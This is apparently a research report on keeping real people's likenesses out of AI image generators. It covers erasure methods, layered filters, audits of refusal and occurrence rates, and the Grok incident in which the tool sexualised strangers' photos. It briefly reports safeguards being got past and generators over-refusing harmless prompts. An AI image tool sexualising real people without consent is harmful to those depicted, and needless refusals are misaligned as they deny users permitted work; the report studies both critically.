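Older methods often removed the target more thoroughly but did far more damage. When ESD retrained all of DreamShaper 8's weights to remove Jolie, the detector never found her, but it recognised other celebrities in only 0.4% of their pictures, compared with 26.2% after UCE. CePU preserves much more, though on DreamShaper 7 nearly one picture in five still showed Jolie. The percentages are consistent with a test of 64 pictures per target, and at that sample size a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of almost 5%.

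### When the user supplies the picture

Private individuals are more at risk from uploaded photographs than from their names, and an edit that works on text prompts may fail on photographs. The clearest evidence concerns nudity, which *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) removed from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using reinforcement learning. The model draws pictures from prompts such as "naked" and gets a higher reward when a classifier finds no nudity and the picture still fits the harmless part of its own caption.

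They also gave starting pictures to models from which five earlier methods, including ESD and MACE, had removed nudity, and asked for a naked person. The results were free of nudity 59% to 94% of the time when the starting picture contained none, but only 8% to 29% of the time when it was already nude. ForceForget reached 96%, so a text-based edit can carry over to uploaded pictures, at least for a broad concept like nudity. ForceForget was not an attempt to erase a face, which is a much narrower target.

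The same experiments show that a model can lose the ability to depict real people even when nobody is trying to remove their likenesses. After ForceForget erased nudity, the GIPHY detector still recognised 90.7% of 2,750 pictures of 110 celebrities. But Han and Li report that models treated with MACE or another method, Co-Erasing, no longer produced the celebrities' likenesses.

Two other methods start from a photograph of the person to remove. *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) works on EG3D, a generative adversarial network, which is an older type of image model than a diffusion model. Another program turns a photograph into a code, and EG3D turns the code back into a face. An earlier method, GUIDE, retrained the generator so that a removed person's code produced an average face. The average face could reveal who had asked for removal, and as more people were removed, everyone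 else began to look average too.

SUGAR trains a small network to choose a different replacement face for each removed person, then retrains the generator to draw that face. This retraining is most likely to degrade other faces with similar codes, so SUGAR adds a penalty of ½ΣFᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², where θᵢ* is one of the generator's original weights, θᵢ is its new value, and Fᵢ estimates how much that weight matters for faces with codes close to the removed ones. The penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most for those faces and leaves unimportant weights nearly free to change.

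Nguyen and colleagues removed between one and 50 people at a time and report results for up to 200. They compared the faces that EG3D generated from the same code before and after the edit, using a face-recognition network that scores identical faces as 1. Removed people scored 0.36 after one removal and 0.24 after 50. For people who were meant to stay, taken from a large collection of portraits, the score fell from 0.57 to 0.36. After 50 removals, they had changed about as much as the one person removed in the smallest test. GUIDE did much worse, scoring 0.01 for the people who were meant to stay.

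The human results are more encouraging. Sixty participants tried to pick out the same person from five pictures. When the model was meant to keep the person, participants succeeded 86% of the time with SUGAR and 1.9% with GUIDE. When the person had been removed, 80% to 100% failed, though random guessing would fail 80% of the time. Participants may have had a way to answer "none of them", since 1.9% is well below the 20% success rate expected from guessing.

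Removal requests would normally arrive over months, so the researchers removed people in four rounds, each starting from the model produced by the previous one. In their pictures, the people who were not meant to be removed remain recognisable with SUGAR but gradually lose their features with GUIDE. Four rounds are too few to show what would happen after hundreds.

*IREU* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) comes closest to the case of a user who uploads a snapshot of a neighbour. It uses FastComposer, a portrait generator based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. An image encoder turns the uploaded photograph into a list of numbers, and the diffusion model draws a face from that list. IREU retrains only the encoder, so that a photograph of a removed person produces somebody else's face.

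To find the numbers that carry identity, a face-swapping program puts a stranger's face on the photograph. The numbers that change most are the ones to alter. If z is the original list and Δz is the original list minus the list for the swapped photograph, the encoder's new target is

z̃ = z + α(M ⊙ Δz)

M contains a 1 for the 40% of numbers that changed most and a 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. α, which the researchers set to 100, controls the size of the shift. A second part of the training keeps the encoder's output for other people's photographs unchanged.

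The researchers removed either one person or five from the model, using one photograph of each. On a similarity scale like SUGAR's, the generated face scored 0.01 or 0.02 against the photograph used in training. It scored 0.15 against photographs of the same person that the encoder had not seen, so the removal carried over to them, but less strongly. Generated portraits of people who were not removed scored 0.55 against those people's photographs after one removal and 0.53 after five.

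Fifty-four participants also compared pictures from before and after the edit. They judged that both showed the same person in about 7% of cases after one removal and 12.5% after five. For an earlier method that edits the diffusion model, the figures were 28% and 59%. The edited encoder also worked in a second generator, PhotoMaker, without further training.

IREU partly solves the upload problem. It needs a photograph of each person, and it helps only in systems that use the edited encoder. Its published test covered only five people at once. It also can't stop somebody from fine-tuning a model on 20 photographs of a neighbour.

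### Changing the face afterwards

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *REVISION*, alter the finished picture instead of the model. Their system, ReVision, uses Gemini-3.5-Flash, a Google model that reads images, to check whether the picture breaks a written policy, for instance by showing a celebrity. If it does, Gemini describes the problem, suggests a replacement such as "random politician" and draws a box around the person. An image editor then makes the change.

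Without the box, the editor sometimes changed bystanders. In one picture, it was told to replace Brad Pitt and also altered the man beside him. ReVision allows changes only where the editor's own mask overlaps the box. On pictures with several people or objects, this reduced unwanted change outside the boxes from 0.166 to 0.058 on a standard measure where 0 means no change.

Before editing, the GIPHY detector's confidence was 0.87 for pictures of Brad Pitt, 0.93 for Donald Trump, 0.90 for Joe Biden and 1.00 for Elon Musk. After editing, it was 0.00 for all four. On a second set of pictures, from another research group, its confidence for Taylor Swift was still 0.04 after editing.

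Like other checks on the finished picture, ReVision works no matter how the likeness got there, but it protects nobody if a user runs the generator without it. A company can change the policy by rewriting a paragraph. ReVision leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it does no lasting damage to the model's ability to draw other people. But it can only replace people whom Gemini flags. Gemini correctly categorised 88.4% of the researchers' test pictures across all types of forbidden content, and a policy about celebrities would not lead Gemini to flag a user's neighbour.

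### What the celebrity detector can't measure

Patel, Singh, Han and their colleagues all relied on the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, an open-source program that compares a face with a fixed set of famous people. It can't test the removal of a private individual because it would find no match for that person before or after the edit, so a method that did nothing would get a perfect score.

The same limit applies when these tests measure damage to other people's likenesses, because those "other people" are celebrities the detector can recognize. If an edit made a model worse at preserving ordinary people's faces from their own uploads, the detector would miss it.

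A low score for the removed celebrity can also have several causes. The model may have drawn a convincing stranger, a distorted face or no face at all. ESD's result on DreamShaper 8 shows why a test also needs pictures of other people, since a model that can't draw any celebrity will always pass a test that covers only the removed one. Even before any removal, the detector recognised Jolie in only 61% of DreamShaper 8's pictures. In the rest, either the model drew her badly or the detector missed her, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

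Methods that replace one face with another can also create accidental resemblances to other real people. After ReVision replaced the four men, the detector sometimes reported a weak match with a different celebrity, at a confidence of 0.11 to 0.26. Singh and colleagues reasonably treat these matches as ambiguous. But the detector would miss a replacement face that happened to look like a schoolteacher, because it checks only against a list of famous faces.

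People may also recognise someone whom the detector misses, since an edit to LeBron James's face would leave his tattoos and jersey number in place. The rating scale that Pham and colleagues gave Qwen does cover body shape, hair and clothing, which is closer to how people recognise each other, but this makes the score harder to interpret because a stranger with a similar haircut gains points.

The face-recognition network in the SUGAR and IREU experiments is better suited to private individuals, since it can compare any two photographs. Some of SUGAR's test faces come from FFHQ, a collection of Flickr portraits of mostly ordinary people. But networks' judgments of which strangers look alike often differ from humans', so friends might still recognize the person despite a low similarity score. Participants in both human studies compared sets of pictures. Showing one picture to people who know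 the person and asking who it is would be a test closer to the law.

### Handling requests

The experiments with ten and 50 people suggest that, as more people are removed, the damage to other people's likenesses would become unacceptable long before the computing cost did. CePU takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card, so 1,000 separate removals would take about 250 hours, which a large company could easily afford. The company would have to repeat the work for each new model, however, and Patel and colleagues tested only one removal at a time.

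That damage would probably be uneven. Nguyen and colleagues found that randomly chosen faces were largely unaffected, while faces close to the removed ones changed most. An actor's brother or double is therefore at greater risk than a stranger. If a network places the faces of some ethnic groups unusually close together, as some face-recognition programs do, each removal could also damage the likenesses of more people in those groups. An average over all the remaining faces would not show these differences.

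ESD, UCE and CePU need only a name, because the model has already learned the face. This suits celebrities, who make up most of the people a model can draw by name. SUGAR and IREU can remove somebody who was not in the model's training data, but that person would have to send in a photograph and prove that it shows them. A company that has the photograph could instead add it to the protected list of an identity classifier. This requires no training, affects other people's pictures only if they falsely match, and is much easier to undo.

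Being able to undo a removal matters because consent changes. Once a company has removed a singer's likeness from a model, her agency can't use the model to make concert posters she has licensed, and she can't use it to edit her own selfies. If she later changes her mind, the company has to go back to an older copy of the weights and repeat every other removal made since. It could keep a separate model for licensed users, but it would need an account check to decide who gets which model. Likeness law depends on who is asking, what they will do with the picture and when a licence expires, but an edit to the weights can't vary with any of these.

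Nor is removal always permanent. Researchers have recovered likenesses from models after erasure, including in tests by Pham and colleagues.

Mistakes are also harder to notice than with a filter. Suppose a portrait service used IREU to remove Woody Allen, and its encoder couldn't distinguish him from his double, Phil Boroff. A filter with the same flaw would refuse Boroff's headshot, and he could complain. The edited encoder would return a portrait of some other man with no error message, and Boroff might conclude that the service just produced poor likenesses.

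## Tests of released generators: name blocklists and layered filters

Most companies leave famous faces in their models and filter requests and images instead. Outsiders can test these filters more easily than edits to the weights, because anyone with an account can send a prompt and see the result. Published tests show that a filter can stop nearly every request that names a celebrity, if the company wants it to. They show much less about people whom the prompt only describes, and almost nothing about private people, such as a neighbour, in uploaded photographs.

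### Matching names

A name blocklist is the simplest filter. The program converts the prompt to a standard form, usually lower case without accents or punctuation, and searches it for each listed name. Before the 2024 US election, the image service Midjourney blocked all requests for pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, confirmed the block in August 2024.

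A longer blocklist soon needs aliases, because many performers have a stage name, a birth name and a nickname, and fans may write each of them in several alphabets. Researchers at Sony AI also needed aliases, because they wanted prompts that described celebrities and characters without naming them. They had three language models list aliases for each one and three check the lists.

Blocklists can also miss alternate spellings. An image model may draw the same actress for "Thandie Newton" and "Thandiwe Newton", but a blocklist catches both names only if someone has entered both. A filter can also block near matches, such as names that differ from a listed name by one letter. This catches typing errors, but a filter protecting Emma Stone would then also block every Emma Stowe.

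Even a name that exactly matches a blocklist entry may belong to someone else. Chris Evans is the name of an American film star, a British radio presenter and many other men. The "John Smith" prompt that mkcoder posted seems to have failed for this reason. Google Cloud returned the celebrity code it uses for prompts, not the one for finished pictures, so the name probably triggered the filter.

Name blocklists can't do much to protect private individuals. Adding "John Smith" to protect one man would block prompts about everyone else with that name, and people could still upload his photograph.

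### From lists to layers

In a 2023 trial of an early DALL·E 3, about 3,500 pictures, or just under 2.6%, contained public figures. Some came from prompts that named nobody, such as a request for an unspecified pop star, so name matching could not catch them. OpenAI lengthened its blocklist and added checks before and after it. ChatGPT could refuse or rewrite a request, and a classifier looked for public figures in the finished picture. In one example, ChatGPT rewrote a request for LeBron James as a jockey to ask for "a professional basketball player".

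OpenAI then ran two tests of 500 prompts each. GPT-4 wrote the first set, which asked for public figures directly. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the early version's pictures and in none of the launch version's, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The second test used prompts from the trial that had seemed likely to produce public figures, often without asking for them outright. About 0.7% of these prompts produced public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image component refused 29.0%, and the rest produced pictures without a public figure.

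GPT-4 identified the people in the pictures and human reviewers checked its labels, so the test could miss anyone GPT-4 didn't recognise. The test still measured error rates for likeness, and OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4o, Sora 2 and ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 contain no comparable figures.

One reason is that OpenAI changed its policy in March 2025 and began to allow pictures of adult public figures who had not opted out. Its filters then had to judge mainly what a picture showed, and much less often who was in it. A list of names is little help with that, so OpenAI relied more on models that can read a whole request or look at a whole picture.

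GPT-4o's image generator had three layers. The chat model could decline to start the job. If it went ahead, text and image classifiers could still block the prompt. Finally, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason about its content policies examined the finished picture. OpenAI measured the system with and without refusals by the chat model:

| Test set | Violating output, without → with chat refusals | Acceptable requests refused, without → with chat refusals |
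|---|---|---|
| Prompts from human testers trying to break the filters | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Prompts written by a program for the same purpose | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Text prompts modelled on real use | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

On the human testers' prompts, the chat model removed about a third of the violations but more than doubled the wrongful refusals. The testers were targeting borderline cases, which even a careful reader would often find hard to judge. On the more realistic prompts, the chat model made little difference to either rate.

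A model that reads the request can use context to distinguish between people named Chris Evans, but its decisions are harder to predict than a blocklist's.

### How much a second check adds

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows what each layer contributes. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce every kind of forbidden picture, let the model draw them, and had an automated grader judge each picture ten times. It then checked which of the violating pictures its filters would have stopped. The model has a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons about the request before drawing.

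| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, the picture check alone would have missed 87 violations, and adding the prompt check cut that to 27. If the two checks' errors were independent, about 20 violations would have got past both. In thinking mode, 56 would have got past two independent checks, and 58 did in the test. The prompt check therefore added nearly as much as an independent check would have.

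OpenAI had trained thinking mode to turn forbidden requests into acceptable pictures, so it produced far fewer violations for the filters to catch. The filters' recall was lower in thinking mode, but the share of all pictures that broke the policy and got past both checks was almost the same in the two modes, at 0.9% and 0.8%.

This advantage wouldn't carry over to consent. Two checks complement each other when each has evidence that the other lacks. For example, a harmless prompt can lead to a bloody picture, which the picture check will detect. But neither the prompt nor the picture normally shows whether a woman at a barbecue agreed to be depicted, so both checks would tend to miss the same cases.

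### Sony AI's audit of fourteen models

The broadest comparison across companies is *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, which Sony AI carried out in March 2026. It tested three downloadable models and eleven that companies run as services. The researchers wrote nine prompts for each of 201 "entities": celebrities, characters from comics, cartoons and games, superheroes and villains, and company logos. Of the 1,809 prompts, 414 concern 46 celebrities, including Julia Roberts, Taylor Swift and the South Korean actor Park Bo-gum.

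Three of the nine prompts contain the name. One is a fixed request to depict the person, and two add a description that a language model wrote. The other six leave out the name. Two are descriptions of about 30 words, two are descriptions of about 60 words, and two are lists of keywords.

The audit has two measures:

refusal rate = prompts that the service refuses / all prompts

occurrence rate = prompts that lead to recognisable content / all prompts

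The refusal rate and the occurrence rate are both percentages of all prompts, including refused ones. A service with a refusal rate of 40% and an occurrence rate of 10% therefore produced unrecognisable pictures for the other 50% of prompts. The researchers used Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a downloadable model that analyses images, to decide which pictures were recognisable.

The downloadable models refused no prompts. The services' overall refusal rates ranged from about 1% for Stability AI's models to 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2. The celebrity category had the second-lowest refusal rate of the five categories, after logos, and by far the lowest occurrence rate.

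### Named and described celebrities

The services in the audit differed sharply in how often they refused prompts naming celebrities. Amazon's two models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80% of all prompts containing a name. The prompts they didn't refuse were mostly for logos, and they refused nearly 100% of named prompts in the other categories, including celebrities. Adding a description to the name did not change how often the services refused. So a company can stop named requests almost completely, at least for people as famous as those Sony AI tested.

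The results for described celebrities look very different:

| Model | Refused: short description | Refused: long description | Refused: keywords | Occurrence: short description | Occurrence: long description | Occurrence: keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 9% | 7% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT Image 1 | 5% | 7% | 2% | 10% | 15% | 16% |
| Imagen 3 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Imagen 4 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 11% |
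| Nano Banana | 39% | 34% | 4% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| Gen-4 Image | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Nova Canvas | 3% | 1% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 7% |
| Titan Image G2 | 18% | 39% | 23% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1% | 0% | 2% | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Stable Image Core 1 | 1% | 0% | 2% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Stable Image Ultra 1 | 2% | 0% | 2% | 8% | 8% | 3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (downloadable) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 12% | 6% |
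| FLUX.1-dev (downloadable) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| PixArt-Sigma (downloadable) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| **Average** | **6%** | **6%** | **4%** | **8%** | **8%** | **7%** |

Gen-4 Image refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity and almost none that only described one. A name blocklist would behave this way, though Runway's error code doesn't show which check was responsible. The overall refusal rate for celebrities was low largely because two thirds of the celebrity prompts contained no name.

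Filtering doesn't explain why described celebrities appeared so rarely, because even the downloadable models, which have no filter, seldom produced a recognisable one. The most likely reason is that the descriptions were too vague. Daniel Craig's short description mentions short dark hair, blue eyes, a strong jaw and stubble, which fits thousands of men. Described superheroes and villains, by contrast, appeared in almost half of all attempts. Wonder Woman, for example, has a tiara, a lasso and a costume that nobody else wears.

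The researchers suggest that developers may also have removed celebrities from the training data, made the models unlearn their faces, or altered the faces in the output. Companies have more reason to take such steps for celebrities than for cartoon characters, because celebrity likenesses raise privacy questions. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations, because each would produce a picture of a stranger.

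The results for the two OpenAI models are consistent with the company's change of policy. DALL·E 3, from when OpenAI tried to block all public figures, had an occurrence rate of 2% on every kind of description. GPT Image 1, the version of the GPT-4o generator for developers, reached 10% to 16%. It is also a more capable model, so the policy change may not explain the whole gap.

The high refusal rates also need careful interpretation. Some apparent likeness refusals by Nano Banana, an image model from Google, may have had nothing to do with likeness. The model refused 39% of short descriptions but only 4% of keyword lists. It had no error code for filtered content, so the researchers counted an "unknown" error as a refusal. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in image models, found that Nano Banana's successor, Nano Banana 2, returned no image for 21.2% of requests, including a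 neutral prompt about a bartender taking an order. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3%.

If Titan blocks 39% of long descriptions that could each fit thousands of people, it may also block many descriptions of nobody in particular. Sony AI sent no matching prompts about invented people, so its audit did not measure over-refusal. Some keyword lists also included the phrase "real-life celebrity", which could trigger a filter by itself.

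### Fame and region

Across all five categories, services refused the more famous entities only about 1.2 times as often as the less famous ones. The researchers had expected filters to favour the most famous names, since someone has to add each entry to a blocklist. The gap in occurrence was larger, at about 1.7 times. Refusal and occurrence rates were similar for entities from "Eastern" countries (mainly in East and Southeast Asia) and "Western" ones (in Europe and North America).

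The comparison by fame has two limitations. Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, generated the list of less famous entities, so everyone on it was famous enough for a small model to name. The result for these moderately famous actors and minor game characters can't be generalised to people with no public profile. Qwen also recognises famous people more easily, which would inflate the gap in occurrence between the more and less famous groups.

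### The detector's mistakes and Sony's interests

Sony AI tested Qwen on 14,809 pictures, and it was right 67.7% of the time. Always answering "no" would have scored 53.5%. Qwen's accuracy and its reported F1 score of 71.3% together imply that it flagged about 86% of the pictures that contained the target and about 48% of those that didn't.

Some of those apparent false alarms may have been correct. Annotators recorded whether a picture contained one particular target, but Qwen was instructed to report any celebrity, character or logo. If a search for one singer returned a photograph of another, reporting the second singer would count as a false alarm. False alarms must have been much rarer in the audit, because the occurrence rate for described celebrities was only 8%.

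Under the same instructions, a prompt describing Daniel Craig counts toward the 8% if the picture contains a different actor, or an unknown man with a Nike logo on his shirt. The rate at which the model drew the person described could therefore be lower than 8%, or higher if Qwen missed celebrities whom their fans would easily recognize.

Sony AI's parent company, Sony Group, has film, music and games businesses and employs some of the researchers directly. One of the characters they tested, Aloy, is the heroine of a Sony game. Sony would benefit if generators refused more, so it has a stake in how permissive they appear. The celebrity results don't look slanted toward making generators seem permissive, since they include the lowest occurrence rates in the audit. The researchers also explain their method in enough detail for a rival to repeat it.

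The audit also predates ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI released the following month, and Images 2.5, released in September. Sony AI tested only text prompts, so the audit has no results for uploaded photographs.

### The mixed category in Images 2.5

OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 warns that the model's greater realism could make deepfakes of real people more convincing. The safeguards now include checking the prompt and any uploaded picture together, which is meant to catch malicious edits. If they were checked separately, a photograph of a neighbour and a request to add handcuffs might both look harmless.

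OpenAI tested two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, with prompts designed to produce violations. Overall, 1.09% of the prompts to Sunburst led to a violating picture that its filters would have let through. On the same test, the rate was 1.41% for Flare and 1.64% for the older Images 2.0.

Depictions of real people fall under "Other". In this category, Sunburst produced a safe picture for 74.5% of prompts, the filters blocked 23.9%, and a violating picture got through for 1.64%. The rate of violating pictures was 1.53% for Flare and 2.08% for Images 2.0, but the differences are too small to rule out chance.

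Images 2.5's 1.64% failure rate is for the whole "Other" category, which mixes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to trick the filters, and requests based on images. OpenAI doesn't break the category down, so the failure rate for real people can't be calculated from this figure. It could be zero if none of the failures involved real people, or 16.4% if a tenth of the prompts concerned real people and all the failures were among them.

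Even a full breakdown wouldn't give a rate for non-consensual likeness, because OpenAI's grader applies OpenAI's policy. If a user asked for a compromising picture of a real woman and the model instead drew her at a barbecue without her consent, the grader could count the image as safe. Some of the 74.5% may be images of this kind.

Figures from different cards can't be read as a trend either. In April's standard-mode test, 0.9% of all the pictures Images 2.0 generated were violating ones that the filters would have missed. In September, when Images 2.0 was the baseline for its successor, 1.64% of prompts led to such a picture. The prompts and the scoring had changed between the tests, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Images 2.0 got worse.

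### Sora 2, Google and the detection of any person at all

Sora 2 had a rule much closer to likeness law. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a video app that, at launch, blocked real people unless they were users who had consented through a special feature. The card doesn't report how often people appeared without their consent despite this block.

The only likeness figures in the card concern nudity and sexual content. They don't measure how well the app kept people who hadn't consented out of videos. When a video used someone's likeness, the filters blocked 98.4% of the forbidden material and allowed 97.6% of the acceptable material. They did slightly worse on videos without a likeness, at 96.0% and 96.2%.

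Google's documentation of the codes includes no error rates for its celebrity filters. One code stands for "Celebrity or child", so a developer who receives it can't tell which of the two triggered the filter.

The GPT-4o card comes closest to a measurement that covers private individuals. OpenAI built a classifier that sorts uploads into realistic adults, realistic children, and pictures with no realistic person. It has no list of names or faces, so it should work as well on private individuals as on celebrities. In a test on nearly 4,000 pictures, it detected 99% of the 2,033 that contained a realistic person. Its precision was 90.5%, so it also wrongly flagged about 210 of the others, or roughly one in nine.

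A service that refused every upload with a person in it could therefore protect almost everyone from being depicted through uploaded photos, but it would also block selfies, family photographs and licensed portraits. Sora 2 restricted uploads showing people at launch. GPT-4o applied the rule only to children, refusing at launch to edit realistic pictures of them. Its classifier correctly identified 97% of children but only 78% of adults, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. More than one in five adults could therefore have trouble editing a picture of themselves.

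### Outside tests with politicians

Most independent audits since 2025 have requested images of politicians in false or sensitive scenes. The Tow Center, a digital journalism research centre, tested six generators for the Columbia Journalism Review by asking them to put fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other public figures at a protest. Grok produced whatever was requested, Sora was highly restricted, and ChatGPT's GPT-4o generator allowed about half of the fifteen.

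OpenAI's policy at the time let GPT-4o draw adult public figures. GPT-4o may have refused the other half because of the protest, because some of them had opted out, or because the chat model responded inconsistently to similar requests. With only fifteen people, a result of about half would also be compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly a quarter to three quarters, even if they were a random sample of public figures.

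NewsGuard tests whether image generators will illustrate false stories. It found that Google's Nano Banana Pro would depict public figures. In February 2026 it asked three leading generators for pictures of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with each of five politicians, and Grok Imagine produced all five, according to The Star's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images ‘in seconds’, study says* (2026).

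Outside tests differed most from OpenAI's own in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI reported that 0.35% of adversarial prompts in its political category led Sunburst to produce a violating picture that its filters missed. In October, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* reported that OpenAI's new generator illustrated false claims about US midterm candidates in 80% of cases. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* reported that the generator also readily made fake newspaper front pages about European leaders.

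The dates suggest that both companies were testing Images 2.5, and both results can be accurate. OpenAI counts pictures that break its policy, and it classed 90.4% of Sunburst's responses to political prompts as safe pictures. NewsGuard counts pictures that support a false claim. If OpenAI's policy permits a fake picture of a candidate, OpenAI would class it as safe and NewsGuard would count it as a failure. The prompts also differed, so the gap between the results doesn't measure how much either company got wrong.

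Repeating a test is more useful than adding a new one, because differences in the questions can't explain a change in the results. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran the Brennan Center's spring tests in October on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) found that chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracies in conversation, though most could not recognise AI-generated images, even their own. So even when a chatbot rejects a false claim, the attached image generator may still illustrate it.

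None of these tests measures consent. A truthful picture of a candidate giving a speech would pass them all, even if she had not agreed to it. A fake picture that counts as a failure could still be lawful under NO FAKES, depending on who publishes it and why.

### What each kind of tester can measure

Unlike outsiders, OpenAI, as the developer, could switch off its filters, see what the model would have drawn, and count how many violations each layer stopped. It can also use real traffic and run thousands of prompts. But it chooses the policy, the prompts and the grader, and it decides which categories to publish, which is how real people came to be merged into "Other".

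Outsiders can test several companies' generators with the same prompts and judge the results by a standard that none of the companies wrote. Sony AI's comparison showed that some services refuse nearly every request for a named celebrity while others rarely refuse, which readers couldn't have learned from the companies' documents. But an outsider usually can't tell which layer blocked a prompt or why, and a company can change its filters at any time after the test.

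Developers could report results for real people separately, broken down by whether the person was named, described or shown in an uploaded image. Outside testers could add harmless prompts about invented people, so that a service that refuses everything no longer looks like the safest one.

Private individuals would still need a different test, because neither the image models nor the detectors can recognize them. Researchers would have to recruit a few hundred volunteers who aren't well known, have other people upload their photographs with both ordinary and compromising requests, and ask the volunteers' friends to identify the people in the resulting pictures. Half of the volunteers could consent to the pictures and half could refuse. A service that can't check who consented would have to treat both groups alike, so it couldn't block more of the forbidden pictures without also blocking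 more of the permitted ones.

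## Incidents and regulators' findings: Grok, Muse Image and downloadable models

In December 2025, X gave its users an easy way to edit strangers' photographs with Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. By outside estimates, users made millions of sexualised pictures within about two weeks. Most of the people shown were probably not famous. The investigations that followed provide evidence of how a real service treated private individuals' photographs, but they do not report error rates.

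### How Grok came to edit strangers' photographs

The fullest account is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's federal privacy law for businesses. People could use Grok inside X, on a separate app and website, or by mentioning @Grok in a conversation on X, where the account would reply. Anyone could see pictures @Grok posted in a public thread, but pictures made in the other two ways stayed private unless the user shared them.

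xAI let @Grok generate pictures in March 2025 and edit them about a month later. In July it introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a person's face during an edit. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and then post the result on X. They no longer had to find and upload a reference image, because the photograph was already there.

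Many users asked Grok to undress or sexualise people in photographs, mostly women and sometimes children. X and xAI told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, disputed this in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), saying that users got what they wanted with simple, direct requests. Some people may have used coded words, but the group's first report on the case, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), documents direct requests that Grok carried out, so evasion can't be the whole explanation.

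Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replied to somebody else's post. At least a quarter of all the posts asked for an image. The rest included ordinary questions, so the 97.5% doesn't measure how often people edited strangers' pictures. In one thread, a teenager posted her own picture with a harmless request, and other users then asked for sexual and degrading versions.

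### Four estimates of the volume

Several researchers tried to count the pictures that @Grok posted publicly. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported an hourly count by Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes. The New York Times (2026) and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated totals. The CCDH's figures come from its *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) and a table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

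| Who counted | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Analysis of pictures posted by @Grok | About 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Review of @Grok's posts | At least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women, 41% of posts |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days | AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 pictures, scaled up to 4.6 million | About 3 million sexualised pictures, 65% of the total, including about 23,000 of children |
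| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Google's Gemini labelled 20,000 pictures | 53% showed people in minimal attire; no estimate of the total |

The newspaper and the CCDH started from similar totals (1.8 million is 41% of about 4.4 million), so the gap between their results must come mainly from what they counted. The newspaper counted only women and called its estimate conservative, while the CCDH included men and children.

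With 20,000 pictures in the sample, chance could shift the CCDH's overall figure by only about 1%. The figure of 23,000 for children is less certain because it corresponds to about 101 pictures in the sample, each standing for about 231 on X. Even if all the labels were correct, sampling error would allow for anything from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

None of these figures is a count of pictures made without consent. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or prompts, or established who had consented. Some pictures may show invented people, or users who asked for edits of themselves.

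The Privacy Commissioner of Canada cited several of the estimates but took no position on the number. He concluded only that such pictures were present, which the companies did not deny.

Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6% of Bouchaud's pictures, or about 1,200 of 20,000. About 10,600 showed people in minimal attire. Even if all 1,200 pictures of public figures were among these, a filter that blocked every one of them would have let through about 9,400 of the 10,600, or almost nine in ten. Gemini probably missed some minor celebrities, but a company's protected list might not contain them either.

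### What the companies changed

Before the scandal, xAI checked prompts and pictures with classifiers, some of which looked for words such as "child". It also used lists of digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, but this method can't detect newly generated pictures. X and xAI told the Commissioner that they began searching for violating pictures on 28 December.

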